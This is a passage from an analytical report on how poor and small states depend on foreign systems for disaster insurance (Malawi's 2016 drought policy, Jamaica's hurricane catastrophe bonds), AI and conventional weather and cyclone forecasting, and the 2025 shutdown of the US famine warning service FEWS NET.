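Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May a national committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people, more than a third of the population, would need food aid before the next harvest. Africa RiskView's estimate was 20,594 people, all in two central districts, while the committee's field studies found the south worst hit.

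ARC investigated the gap. African Risk Capacity (2016), its statement of 14 November, reported that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's own ground measurements, so the rainfall data was not the cause. Household surveys, carried out with researchers from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, traced the error to the type of maize the program assumed. It assumed varieties that take 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day type. Early maize is often a sensible choice in a dry country, but that season's rain came at the wrong times for it. According to Reeves, the researchers found that 60 per cent of the maize planted was the early kind. Correcting the crop raised the estimated number of people affected to about 2 million, a hundred times the original figure. ARC issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about US$8.1 million.

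The money arrived in January 2017, but Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. The policy therefore failed on speed, its main selling point. The payout covered about 2 per cent of the US$395 million that the government and the UN thought the response would cost. Even if the model had counted all 6.5 million people, the payout would have been capped at US$30 million, less than 8 per cent of the cost.

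ARC said that the corrected result reasonably represented conditions on the ground, but the count was still less than a third of the committee's. Part of the remaining gap arose because the policy was meant to count only people hurt by that season's low rainfall, while many Malawians were hungry because food prices had jumped or because they had not recovered from the year before. A government could reasonably buy such narrow cover if it understood what it was buying. But Reeves found other weaknesses that are harder to defend. The program compared rainfall with the median of only the previous five seasons, most of which had been dry, so a bad year could look normal. It also ignored the effect of that year's heat on the crop and gave no extra weight to dry spells at the stages of growth when they do most harm. ARC conceded several of these points in a private presentation, describing the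 outcome as a "perfect storm" in which errors that usually cancel out had all pushed the same way.

ARC rejected the findings of ActionAid, which campaigns against this kind of insurance, and told reporters that it had worked closely with Malawian experts on the settings, VOA reported. That was accurate, and Malawi's government had agreed to the crop assumption, but the assumption was out of date. ARC maintained that nobody had the data to know this at the time. Its own interim analysis suggested another cause, that the people adjusting the program had concentrated on matching the results of past droughts. A model that fits every earlier drought can still be wrong about the next one if farmers have changed their seed.

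The errors could also favour Malawi. ARC calculated that the same kind of policy would have paid US$15.6 million in the previous season, when 2.8 million people needed food. Malawi would have received nearly twice as much for a crisis less than half the size. ARC presumably meant this as evidence that the insurance was worth having, but it is also evidence that payouts did not follow need closely.

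### What regional ownership changed

African governments had founded ARC, and Malawi was a member when the model went wrong. This did not prevent the mistake, because neither ARC's staff nor the finance ministry had the necessary knowledge of Malawian fields. Researchers at a Malawian university noticed it because somebody asked farmers what they had planted. The African credit rating agency could have the same problem, although its supporters expect analysts from the region to notice what outsiders miss.

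Ownership probably helped Malawi get the decision changed. ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a refusal. One senior official told Reeves that ARC's staff turned down the government's request for a review, and the government then had to take its case to the board. In September 2016 a newspaper reported the finance minister as saying that a payment of US$4 million had been agreed, which sounds like bargaining, though ARC denied negotiating. Germany said publicly that it wanted no precedent for renegotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. Even so, ARC, which answered to African governments, rewrote a policy after the season was over, something private investors would have had no reason to do.

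Malawi had less influence over the design of the cover. Because the national index had failed, its officials wanted separate policies for different regions, as Kenya had, but did not get them. ARC says the subject came up but was not discussed thoroughly. Officials also wanted to use readings from the country's own rain gauges but were offered a choice of three satellite datasets. Some of them had advised against buying the policy at all. They told Reeves that those in charge went ahead partly because they had expected the World Bank to pay the premium and, when it did not, felt they should still follow its advice and that of the G7 countries. ARC also had to approve Malawi's plan for spending the payout.

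### Jamaica's catastrophe bond and Hurricane Beryl

Jamaica's policy works through a catastrophe bond. Investors buy the bond from the World Bank, which holds their money and agrees to insure Jamaica on matching terms. Jamaica pays a premium, which goes to the investors as extra interest. The investors get their money back when the bond matures, unless a qualifying storm comes first, in which case some or all of the money goes to Jamaica.

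Donors paid for Jamaica's first bond, in 2021. The government paid for the second, in April 2024. It provided US$150 million of cover and cost about 60 per cent more per dollar of cover than the first. It used a map of 19 boxes on and around the island, each with its own air pressure limit. The bond paid out if a hurricane's centre passed through a box with a pressure at or below that box's limit, since lower central pressure tends to mean a stronger storm. The minimum payout was 30 per cent of the cover, or US$45 million, and it rose as the pressure fell.

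Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. At its closest, its central pressure was about 959 millibars and rising, according to *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, in the trade publication Artemis. Artemis reckoned that the storm had crossed two boxes, with limits of 950 and 940 millibars. One of the bond's investors counted six boxes, Insurance Journal (2024) reported, but agreed that the pressure had been too high for a payout in any of them. The neighbouring box had a limit of 960, so Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection in London, estimates that the bond would have paid if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's told Fortune, in *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), that the miss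 was only one or two millibars, which is hard to reconcile with the published limits for the boxes that Artemis identified.

After the near miss, the V20, a group of countries highly exposed to climate change, complained that the rigid trigger protected investors and left Jamaica vulnerable, and Caribbean leaders asked for a review of such bonds. But Meenan makes a good case that this was not basis risk. The bond was meant for losses that Jamaica should expect about once in 42 years. Beryl cost about US$200 million, or 1.1 per cent of GDP, and was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, so losses on that scale come about once every five years. A shift of 15 kilometres would have brought Jamaica at least US$45 million, but by this reasoning that payout would have been the anomaly, because Beryl was a fairly ordinary hurricane.

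Meenan also notes that Jamaica had enough money available from other sources to cover its costs, which were between US$85 million and US$200 million. But most of that money was a US$207 million line of credit, which Jamaica does not appear to have used and would have had to repay. CCRIF's payout of US$26.9 million was less than a third of the US$85 million the government budgeted for recovery.

### The payouts after Hurricane Melissa

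Melissa made landfall with an estimated pressure of 892 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025), far lower than the bond required for a payout. The bond's calculation agent, the American firm AIR Worldwide, confirmed a full payout nine days after landfall. CCRIF's cyclone policies pay according to a modelled loss, which combines the storm's intensity with data on the buildings and other assets in its path. CCRIF (2025) was faster, announcing a payout of US$70.8 million on 31 October, three days after landfall, and sending the first US$8 million on 3 November. It added US$21.1 million under a separate policy for heavy rain.

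The table compares the two storms, with amounts in millions of US dollars. The loss figure for Beryl comes from Meenan, and the one for Melissa comes from The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026).

| | Beryl, 2024 | Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total loss | 200 | 8,800 |
| Catastrophe bond | 0 | 150 |
| CCRIF | 26.9 | 91.9 |
| Share of loss paid | 13% | 2.7% |

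Parametric insurance thus covered a larger share of the losses from Beryl than from the more destructive Melissa, even though the bond paid nothing after Beryl and its full value after Melissa. This happened because payouts are capped. CCRIF sells at most US$150 million of cover per hazard, and it said after Beryl that it was never meant to cover all the losses on the ground. Jamaica bought the insurance to have cash in the first weeks after a disaster, and it received that cash.

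CCRIF's smaller members can get very little. After Beryl it paid Grenada's government about US$44 million but St Vincent and the Grenadines only US$1.86 million. CCRIF's *A Synopsis of How Our Members Used their Payouts following Hurricane Beryl* lists payments by St Vincent to poor households, farmers and fishers that alone total US$6.85 million, more than three times what it received. The small payout could reflect a low modelled loss or just a small policy. CCRIF calls itself "owned, operated, and registered in the Caribbean", but Caribbean ownership does not make its loss estimates accurate, just as African ownership did not make ARC's accurate.

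Jamaica depends on foreigners at each step of the bond, including for the storm data. The payout is calculated from the pressure and path that the US National Hurricane Center reports, using the agency's working data, which Artemis says cannot be revised afterwards. But the investors cannot easily withdraw, because they have already handed over their money. Jamaica is therefore covered until the bond matures, though a new bond could then cost much more or find no buyers.

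### The case for a fixed trigger

The World Bank has responded to critics by defending the fixed trigger as the core of the product. "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print," Michael Bennett of its treasury told Fortune. His colleague George Richardson added that a bond that pays more often will cost more. A trigger that governments could dispute would also cost more, because investors would charge for the risk that a government might argue its way to a payout. Germany presumably had this worry about Malawi.

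The argument for a fixed rule works well for Jamaica, because anyone with the storm's track and the map of boxes can check the answer within hours. It works less well for Malawi, where the payout is based on a modelled count of people affected. That count is closer to what a government cares about than air pressure is, but it depends on a long series of assumptions that few people in the country could examine. Six months after ARC announced the payout, Reeves could find no detailed public analysis of the modelled drought. Insurers can reasonably insist on a fixed rule when both sides can test it before they sign.

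Fast cover is also expensive relative to what it pays on average. Jamaica's third bond, issued in May 2026, provides US$200 million of cover for four years. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), investors receive a risk margin of 6.75 per cent a year, about US$13.5 million, against an expected annual loss of 2.48 per cent, about US$5 million. If the premium roughly equals the margin, Jamaica pays about US$2.70 for each dollar it can expect to get back. That can still be worthwhile for a rare catastrophe, because Jamaica would need almost 15 years to build up US$200 million by saving the same premium, and a hurricane could strike before then.

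The new bond also complicates Richardson's point. Its modelled chance of paying something is 3.86 per cent a year, or once in 26 years, compared with 2.34 per cent for the 2024 bond. Yet its margin is slightly lower than the roughly 7 per cent that CVF-V20 (2024) gave for the earlier bond. A more generous trigger does cost more under the same market conditions, but investor demand can matter as much, and 25 investors bought the 2026 bond compared with 15 in 2024. Part of the difference in odds may also come from the modeller, since the World Bank used Moody's RMS for the first time in 2026 and two firms can estimate different odds for the same storms. Moody's RMS belongs to the same group as the credit rating agency, which raised Jamaica's rating by one notch in December 2025, citing its disaster planning among the reasons. Jamaica now gets both a credit rating and the odds on its hurricane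 cover from one American company.

### Better settings, second triggers and reserves

ARC's main reform was to have a separate committee check how each country sets up Africa RiskView. ARC's boards heard the proposal for this Customisation Review Committee in January 2017, the month Malawi's payout arrived, according to the committee's terms of reference in African Risk Capacity (2021). The committee recommends improvements to the government's technical team. This is useful, but it can only compare the settings with existing evidence. Household surveys revealed Malawi's error, and the cheapest protection against a repeat would be to survey farmers' seed choices before each policy begins.

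Since 2017, CCRIF has offered a feature that can provide a minimum payment when the modelled loss from a cyclone or earthquake is too low to trigger the main policy, according to Intelligent Insurer's *CCRIF expands cover and introduces new risk model*. Its rainfall policies have extra triggers for wet seasons and localised events. These additions make a complete miss less likely, but it can still happen. After heavy rain in Guatemala in June 2025, the modelled loss was below the main threshold and neither extra trigger applied, so Guatemala received nothing, according to CCRIF's *Covered Area Rainfall Events* (2025). Reeves suggests a fund that would pay when the model has plainly missed a real crisis. ARC had no such fund, and had told ActionAid that it did not expect basis risk to be an issue at the national level.

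A government can spend reserves without waiting for a trigger. Jamaica uses savings and credit for frequent storms, CCRIF for worse ones and the bond for the worst, so it still has money if one of them does not pay. Malawi had almost nothing to fall back on besides its policy. It had also insured against a drought expected about once in five years. In a cost-benefit analysis that ARC had requested, the economists Clarke and Hill concluded that a regular budget allocation suits such frequent losses better than insurance does. They reasoned that an insurer has to charge perhaps 50% more than it pays out on average, so a government that expects to claim every few years would usually do better to save the premiums. But if a drought had come in the first year of saving, Malawi's fund would have held only US$4.7 million, less than the US$8.1 million that the insurance paid late. A poor government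 also finds it hard to leave a reserve unspent, especially if hunger is a constant threat.

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17 but later bought cover again. In August 2024 it received US$11.2 million after an El Niño drought, with finance from the African Development Bank, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. The payout was meant to support more than 350,000 households, or at most US$32 each.

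## Weather forecasts and cyclone warnings made abroad

The US National Hurricane Center in Miami supplied both the air pressure readings used to settle Jamaica's insurance claims and the forecasts that reached the island before each storm. Most small states depend on foreign agencies for forecasts to a similar degree. With recent AI models, a desktop computer can produce a good ten-day forecast for Malawi. But each forecast still starts from a foreign centre's estimate of current atmospheric conditions, and that estimate is least accurate where there are few weather stations.

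### From a weather balloon to a warning

A warning begins with observations. Ground stations record pressure, temperature, wind and rain, and balloons carry instruments through the atmosphere, usually twice a day. Satellites cover the oceans and the many countries with few stations. National weather services share much of this data through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, so a balloon over Malawi improves forecasts for neighbouring countries too.

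A few large centres combine the observations into an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, called the analysis. They start from their own previous forecast and correct it wherever they have a measurement, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. For example, a centre forecasts 26 degrees at some height over Lilongwe, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a balloon measures 24 degrees, with a typical error of 1. The usual method weights each number by the inverse square of its typical error, so the balloon gets four-fifths of the weight and the estimate becomes 24.4 degrees. Without a balloon or satellite measurement, the estimate stays at 26, and the next forecast starts from that error.

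A forecast model then calculates how the atmosphere will change from its estimated current state. For tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons, the WMO designates regional centres to interpret the results. Miami covers the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and a French office on La Réunion covers the south-west Indian Ocean. Fiji's weather service covers much of the South Pacific, so a small state can run one of these centres. Finally, each national service adds what it knows about local rivers and hillsides and issues the warning.

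### How an AI model forecasts the weather

Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations for air movement and heat in each box, in short time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, runs the leading model. Its boxes are about 9 kilometres wide, and it runs 50 forecasts at once from slightly different starting points to show how uncertain the outlook is. Running the model this way takes a supercomputer. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) note in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* that many African forecasting centres lack the infrastructure to run such models in enough detail.

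An AI model replaces the equations with a formula that engineers fit to past weather. Most of the data comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running a 2016 version of its forecasting system over decades of old observations. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, the model that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built for storms. The model takes two snapshots of the world's weather, six hours apart, and produces the next one. Each snapshot it produces has 84 numbers, such as temperature, humidity and wind at various heights, for about a million points on the globe.

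In training, the engineers compared these outputs with ERA5 data for the same moment and adjusted the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this more than 500,000 times. In the later stages they switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's daily analyses, because the model receives those in real use. They also made the model forecast up to eight steps in a row, so that it would learn to keep its own errors from growing.

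The operator gives the model the two latest analyses, and it calculates the weather six hours ahead. The program feeds each result back in, and after 60 rounds it has a 15-day forecast. A string of 32 random numbers makes each run slightly different, so many runs together show the range of likely outcomes.

One 15-day forecast takes about a minute on a single specialised chip. At that rate, 1,000 forecasts take about 16 hours of chip time, which Google spreads over 256 chips to finish in a few minutes. Training takes far more computing. *Enhancing a high resolution data-driven weather prediction model with surface descriptors* (2026) reports that a complete retraining of Bris, an AI model from the Norwegian weather service, MET Norway, takes 24,000 hours on a graphics processor. At an assumed price of US$2 an hour, each attempt would cost US$48,000, and the paper describes repeated attempts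 as too expensive even for research.

### Malawi's forecast in a box

Malawi's weather service has tested whether a poor country can run such a model itself. It worked with MET Norway and ECMWF on a pilot from April to October 2025, according to MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025). WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026) gives the cost as 245,000 Swiss francs.

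The partners used Bris, which builds on ECMWF's AI model. As used in Norway, Bris forecasts in squares 2.5 kilometres wide over the Nordic countries and 31 kilometres wide elsewhere. Ostvand, the project's manager, says the team adapted it to cover Malawi and converted coarse global data into more detailed starting conditions. Bris runs inside Forecast-in-a-Box, ECMWF software that prepares the starting data, runs the model and draws the maps.

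Mtilatila's *AI for EW4All in Malawi* reports that a ten-day forecast took only two minutes on one graphics processor and 19 minutes on a Mac Studio desktop computer. Early results were comparable to ECMWF's forecasts, but the model needed to improve on extreme weather, which a warning service most needs to get right. In July 2026 the service was still testing the AI forecasts beside conventional ones, especially for heavy rain, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026).

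The caution seems justified. The fine detail in Bris presumably comes from training on Nordic weather, and Malawi has no comparable record for training it on African thunderstorms. A similar mismatch spoiled Malawi's drought insurance, when the insurer's program was based on the wrong type of maize. This time the government is checking for a mismatch before it relies on the model. It also has help from MET Norway, which has worked with the Malawian service since 2019.

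More observations may help Malawi more than a better model. An international fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, is spending US$3.8 million to repair four ground stations and install Malawi's first upper-air station in 15 years, which will launch weather balloons. That is more than ten times the cost of the AI project. The fund's director, Markus Repnik, said that such investments in Africa can reduce forecast uncertainty by more than 30 per cent in the regions where they matter most, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Launches K6.6 Billion Programme to Strengthen Weather Forecasts*. Repnik has an interest in saying so, but Nath and colleagues cite growing evidence that missing observations degrade AI models at least as much as physics-based ones.

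Running the model at home still leaves Malawi dependent on other countries. Malawi could keep using a copy of Bris if Norway ended the partnership, but each forecast needs a fresh analysis of the current state of the atmosphere, which Malawi cannot make. If the supply of analyses stopped, the last forecast would be useless within about two weeks. A complete cut-off is unlikely, because several countries produce global analyses and some publish them. But switching to another source could make the forecasts worse, because an AI model works best with the kind of analysis it was trained on.

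Upgrades are a more ordinary problem. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), Google's paper on its latest general weather model, explains that Google trained the model on data up to 30 June 2026 to include output from a recent upgrade of ECMWF's forecasting system. The older WeatherNext 2, which anyone can download, was trained on no data after 2024. A small service with a copied model would have to update it after each such upgrade or accept that its forecasts might get worse, even though nobody had cut it off.

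Sharing one forecast among several countries is cheaper still. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) describes a South African system that stores a global AI forecast in a database and sends warnings over WhatsApp. Neighbours such as Eswatini, Malawi and Madagascar could join for the price of a small server, US$40 to US$250 a month. The operator would have to give each country access through the database's firewall and could later withdraw it, so these countries would depend on a nearby supplier instead of a distant one.

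### How accurate the models are over Africa

Nath and colleagues compared African rainfall forecasts from three of Google's AI models against a benchmark, ECMWF's physics-based model. They corrected all the forecasts, which were from 2020 to 2025, in the same way against rainfall records, to imitate what a national weather service would do before using them. They then scored each forecast's full range of possible outcomes.

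Lower scores are better. If 20 millimetres of rain falls, a forecast that was certain of 20 millimetres scores 0, and one that was certain of no rain scores 20. A forecast that gave equal chances to 20 millimetres and no rain scores 5, so it gets credit for expressing uncertainty.

The AI models' scores were typically about 5 per cent better than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. The gain reached 7 to 10 per cent in some seasons in eastern and southern Africa, but was 3 to 5 per cent in the Congo Basin, which has few weather observations. Above 2,000 metres the AI models had no clear advantage, partly because their grid squares, about 25 kilometres across, are too large to show how mountains affect rain. Forecasts were worst in the West African rainy season, when ECMWF's model did no better than historical averages beyond five to seven days. The AI models beat the averages for slightly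 longer.

A gain of 5 per cent would not change many decisions. For a poor country, it matters more that a model it could run itself did at least as well over most of the continent as one that needs a European supercomputer.

The test also shows how hard it is to check forecasts in Africa. The continent has so few rain gauges that the researchers used three estimates combining satellite and gauge data. One comes from the American and Japanese space agencies, another from the University of California, and a third from US government forecasters, who developed it for the American famine warning service. These records disagree. In dry areas, the Californian one made every model look worse than historical averages, while the other two showed almost no difference between the models and the averages. The researchers suspect a quirk in the Californian record. Africa's forecasts and the data for judging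 them therefore come largely from abroad. Malawi could check both against its own rain gauges if it has enough of them.

### Google's cyclone model and the forecasters in Miami

AI models trained only on reconstructions of past weather tend to forecast a cyclone's path well and its strength badly. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and a grid with 30-kilometre squares averages them with the calmer air nearby. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model, for example, forecast storm strength less accurately than a simple historical average. A weather service that trusted it would have expected a storm in about the right place but been unprepared for the wind.

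In August 2026, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues introduced a correction for forecasts of cyclone strength in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. In tests on 2025 storms, it reduced the error to about a third of its previous size, according to Lowry. It did not yet cover the ensemble, the set of many forecasts that professional forecasters prefer.

DeepMind avoided the fault by also training its model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, including their peak winds. Staff of the US National Hurricane Center co-wrote the paper on the model, which appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. The table compares the extra warning time the model gave, for the same size of error, with the warning time two physics-based models had gained over roughly a decade.

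| Forecast | Physics-based model | Its own gain in about a decade | DeepMind's further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | ECMWF's ensemble | 22 hours | 27 hours |
| Strength | HWRF, a US hurricane model | 31 hours | 40 hours |

The gains were fairly uniform across the oceans, and Alet and colleagues found no clear sign that they depended on how close a storm was to land. That is good news for islands in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. But in most waters outside the Atlantic, no aircraft routinely fly into storms, so the recorded storm strengths there are mostly estimates from satellite images.

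The Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's to some of the model blends that guide its forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its model helped the center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) recounts that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore, while conventional models at first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana.

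Averages over a season are better evidence than single storms. Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model forecast storm paths better than every other publicly available model, and its five-day error was up to 30 per cent smaller than the error in the center's official forecast. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as accurate as the official ones. Lowry took these figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. His co-authorship is a reason for some care, but the forecasts and the storms' paths are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

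A small weather service that followed the free model instead of the center in Miami would get more accurate forecasts of a storm's path on average, but it would have to take on work that the center now does for it. AI models can shift a storm's forecast path sharply from one run to the next, as DeepMind's did for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September 2026, although its errors were still much smaller than the official forecast's. The center's forecasters deliberately change their forecasts gradually, and accept some loss of accuracy, because a government cannot order an evacuation and cancel it a few hours later. Dan Brown, who runs the center's forecasting operations, says that an algorithm also does not look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's present structure.

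The model's probabilities are more useful to a small country than its single forecast path. The average error in position three days ahead is about 100 kilometres, wider than many islands, so a single path is a poor guide to whether an island will be hit. DeepMind now runs 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Suppose a port can secure its cranes and boats for US$1 million and would lose US$20 million if hurricane winds caught it unprepared. Securing them pays off, on average, whenever the chance of such winds is above 5 per cent. If the true chance were exactly 5 per cent, two or three of 50 scenarios would typically have hurricane winds at the port, but luck could easily make it one or four. With 1,000 scenarios, the number would be about 50, give or take seven, which is a much firmer basis for a decision. Probabilities also let the port, rather than the supplier, decide what level of risk justifies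 action.

DeepMind has published the code and parameters of the cyclone model and of WeatherNext 2, and Google lets anyone use, change and share them. Google could stop publishing its own forecasts, but it could not take back copies of the models that weather services had already downloaded. The newest model, WeatherNext 3, is not on Google's list of downloads. The published models' storm records use wind speeds from US agencies, which average the wind over one minute. Some other services average it over ten minutes, which gives a lower figure for the same storm. A service that runs the cyclone model in Fiji has to allow for this difference before comparing the result with its own warning levels.

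### Europe's shared centre

Through ECMWF, countries pool their resources to run a forecasting system that none of the smaller ones could build alone. More than 30 states, nearly all of them European, support it, and its full members contribute roughly in proportion to national income. This gives Iceland and Luxembourg a share in a supercomputer and a vote on how the centre develops. ECMWF and several European weather services also share a toolkit for building AI models, which MET Norway used to build its Bris model.

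Countries that don't belong to ECMWF can use its data but have no vote in it. ECMWF put its real-time forecasts under an open licence in October 2025, although users who want the full data quickly may have to pay for delivery. Its members could reverse this policy, but they have good reasons to keep it. They want other countries' observations in return, and data from weather balloons launched in Africa also improves forecasts for Europe. A small state has nothing to offer the suppliers of most other foreign systems.

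Alet and colleagues note that hurricane forecasters usually get ECMWF's physics-based ensemble about 12 hours after the observations it is based on. AI models can use ECMWF's analysis and finish earlier, so a small weather service may get a forecast sooner by running its own AI model on European data than by waiting for the European forecast.

Shareef argues that small island states should build shared technical bodies through regional groups such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. These states could not afford a second ECMWF, and with open data they do not need one. For far less money, a regional team could test free models against local rain gauges and storm records, which Europe cannot do.

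### American forecasts after the 2025 cuts

The United States offers more than anyone else, including the National Hurricane Center's forecasts, aircraft flights into Atlantic storms and a large share of the world's weather satellites. It charges other governments nothing, but they have no say in its budget. In the first half of 2025, its National Weather Service lost more than 500 employees through dismissals and early retirement, and stopped or reduced balloon launches at about a dozen of its roughly 90 sites. In August the service got permission to fill about 450 posts. The White House also proposed closing most of the parent agency's research arm, which had helped develop the American hurricane models, but Congress largely refused.

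In June 2025 the US defence department gave forecasters a few days' notice that it would stop sharing microwave images from its weather satellites, citing cybersecurity. These images show a storm's structure beneath its clouds, even at night, and can reveal that it is about to strengthen. After forecasters protested, the department postponed the cut-off and then dropped it. Although the decision was unrelated to the Caribbean, the islands there would have been among the first to suffer, and they had no formal way to object.

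The cuts have not visibly damaged the center's cyclone forecasts, which were good for Melissa that October. But improvements from AI may be masking some of the harm. A model that adds a day of warning would more than make up for a modest loss of observations, so forecasts would improve overall but still be worse than they could have been. Countries that rely on ECMWF are affected too, because the European analysis also uses data from American balloons and satellites. The US also supports about ten balloon stations in the Caribbean, and these are the ones the region's governments would have most reason to prepare to replace.

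### China's MAZU warning system

China's offer also covers the last stages of the chain. MAZU, the China Meteorological Administration's warning system, combines satellite and radar data with physics-based and AI models. The version for cities, MAZU-Urban, also gives users emergency plans and safety advice for each type of disaster and answers their questions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025). Gong (2025) reports in *China's Climate Early Warning AI System* that China donated MAZU-Urban to Djibouti and Mongolia in July 2025, after trials in 35 countries and regions.

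By April 2026 more than 40 national weather agencies were using MAZU's cloud services, and seven countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia, Solomon Islands, Jordan and Sri Lanka, had customised versions, according to China Daily. China plans to extend the system to 30 countries over five years, the Associated Press of Pakistan reported in *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries*. These figures come from the Chinese agency and friendly media, and they measure how widely MAZU is used, not how accurate it is. DeepMind's forecasts have been publicly compared with the official ones for two hurricane seasons, and MAZU's warnings need a similar test.

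The arrangements differ between countries. Two Pakistani specialists spent three weeks in China helping to develop Pakistan's version of the warning system, according to the China Meteorological Administration's *CMA and PMD Cooperate in Joint Development of Cloud-based Early Warning System*, so Pakistan probably has people who know something about how it works. Djibouti's cooperation has three stages, according to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website. It starts with a port service and a warning dashboard, continues with monitoring terminals across the country, and ends with warnings for inland towns.

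MAZU suits a country with very few forecasters because it gives them something close to a finished warning. Its suppliers therefore make more of the decisions that depend on local conditions, such as how much rain should trigger an alert in a city with poor drains. Donation also leaves open questions such as where the cloud servers are, who pays for updates, and whether the country could keep running the system if relations with China worsened.

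The terminals in Djibouti may matter most in the long run, because they will produce observations the country has never had. If Djibouti shares these observations through the WMO, every centre's forecasts for the country will improve, including Europe's and America's. If the data go only to China, MAZU could become the best system for Djibouti because no other supplier has the measurements. Before the terminals are installed, Djibouti should decide who will receive their data.

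## The 2025 shutdown of the US famine warning service

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is an American service that projects, up to eight months ahead, how many people in some of the world's poorest countries will need food aid. The United States created it in 1985, after the famine in Ethiopia, and still funds it. It went offline in late January 2025, during President Trump's freeze on foreign aid, and its website stayed down for nearly five months. Cuts to the US weather service that year threatened to reduce forecasts gradually, but FEWS NET was withdrawn completely. The countries that lost the service had no part in the decision.

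### How FEWS NET projects hunger

American government agencies and the Climate Hazards Center at the University of California, Santa Barbara, supply FEWS NET with data on rainfall, land and crops. Local staff add food prices, wages, the health of livestock and reports of fighting. According to Button (2026), *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, analysts then write down assumptions about the coming months, such as a poor rainy season, and work out how these would affect the food and income of typical households. From this they estimate conditions across a whole area, and they list events that would change the result, such as an outbreak of fighting.

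Rainfall alone is not enough to estimate hunger, as an invented example shows. Suppose a poor family normally grows 40 per cent of the food it needs, buys 50 per cent with its wages and gets 10 per cent from its goats. A drought halves the harvest, so the family loses 20 percentage points. Maize prices rise by half while wages stay the same, so the family can buy only two-thirds as much as before and loses another 17 points. It now has 63 per cent of the food it needs, but a model based only on the harvest would give 80 per cent. A similar gap arose in Malawi in 2016, when the drought insurer's model counted only people hurt by low rainfall.

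### The five-phase hunger scale

FEWS NET reports its results on the scale of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system. The scale has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and a fifth called catastrophe for a household or famine for an area. People in Phase 3 (crisis) or worse need urgent help.

An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20 per cent of its people have reached or passed. If a district of 100,000 people has 3,000 in catastrophe, 12,000 in emergency and 20,000 in crisis, the map shows it in crisis, because 35 per cent of its people are in crisis or worse but only 15 per cent are in emergency or worse. The map shows this even though 15,000 people are in a worse phase. Famine has a stricter test. At least 20 per cent of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children must be acutely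 malnourished, and hunger or related disease must be killing at least two people in every 10,000 each day.

Under the IPC, a committee from the government, UN agencies and charities in each country examines the evidence and agrees on a classification. In West Africa and the Sahel, a regional system called the Cadre Harmonisé does this. FEWS NET uses the IPC's rules but reaches its own conclusions, which may differ from the national committee's. It also warns of a "risk of famine" when famine is a credible but not the most likely outcome.

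### From the stop-work order to the relaunch

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which funded FEWS NET, sent a stop-work order on 27 January 2025 to Chemonics International, the contractor that managed the service, according to the news site Context. The website was offline by 30 January. FEWS NET covered nearly 30 countries, according to *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025). The archive went offline along with the new reports, which mattered because a warning depends on knowing whether conditions are better or worse than before. Erin Lentz of the University of Texas told Context that missing data are hard to rebuild afterwards.

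Some of the scientific work continued. The US Geological Survey put limited information on its own site, though its programme manager called this "in no way a replacement". The Climate Hazards Center's archive of monthly seasonal forecast calls starts in February 2025, just after the shutdown. In March, CNN (2025) reported that a waiver for humanitarian work would apparently cover FEWS NET, but aid workers did not yet know what would resume or when.

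The service returned in stages. Some work restarted in mid-April, according to Michigan Public's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025). FEWS NET used to publish dozens of reports a year, but Mersie counted only one between January and late June in *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* (2025). The website reopened on 24 June with a global update covering the months to September, and the data tool followed in August.

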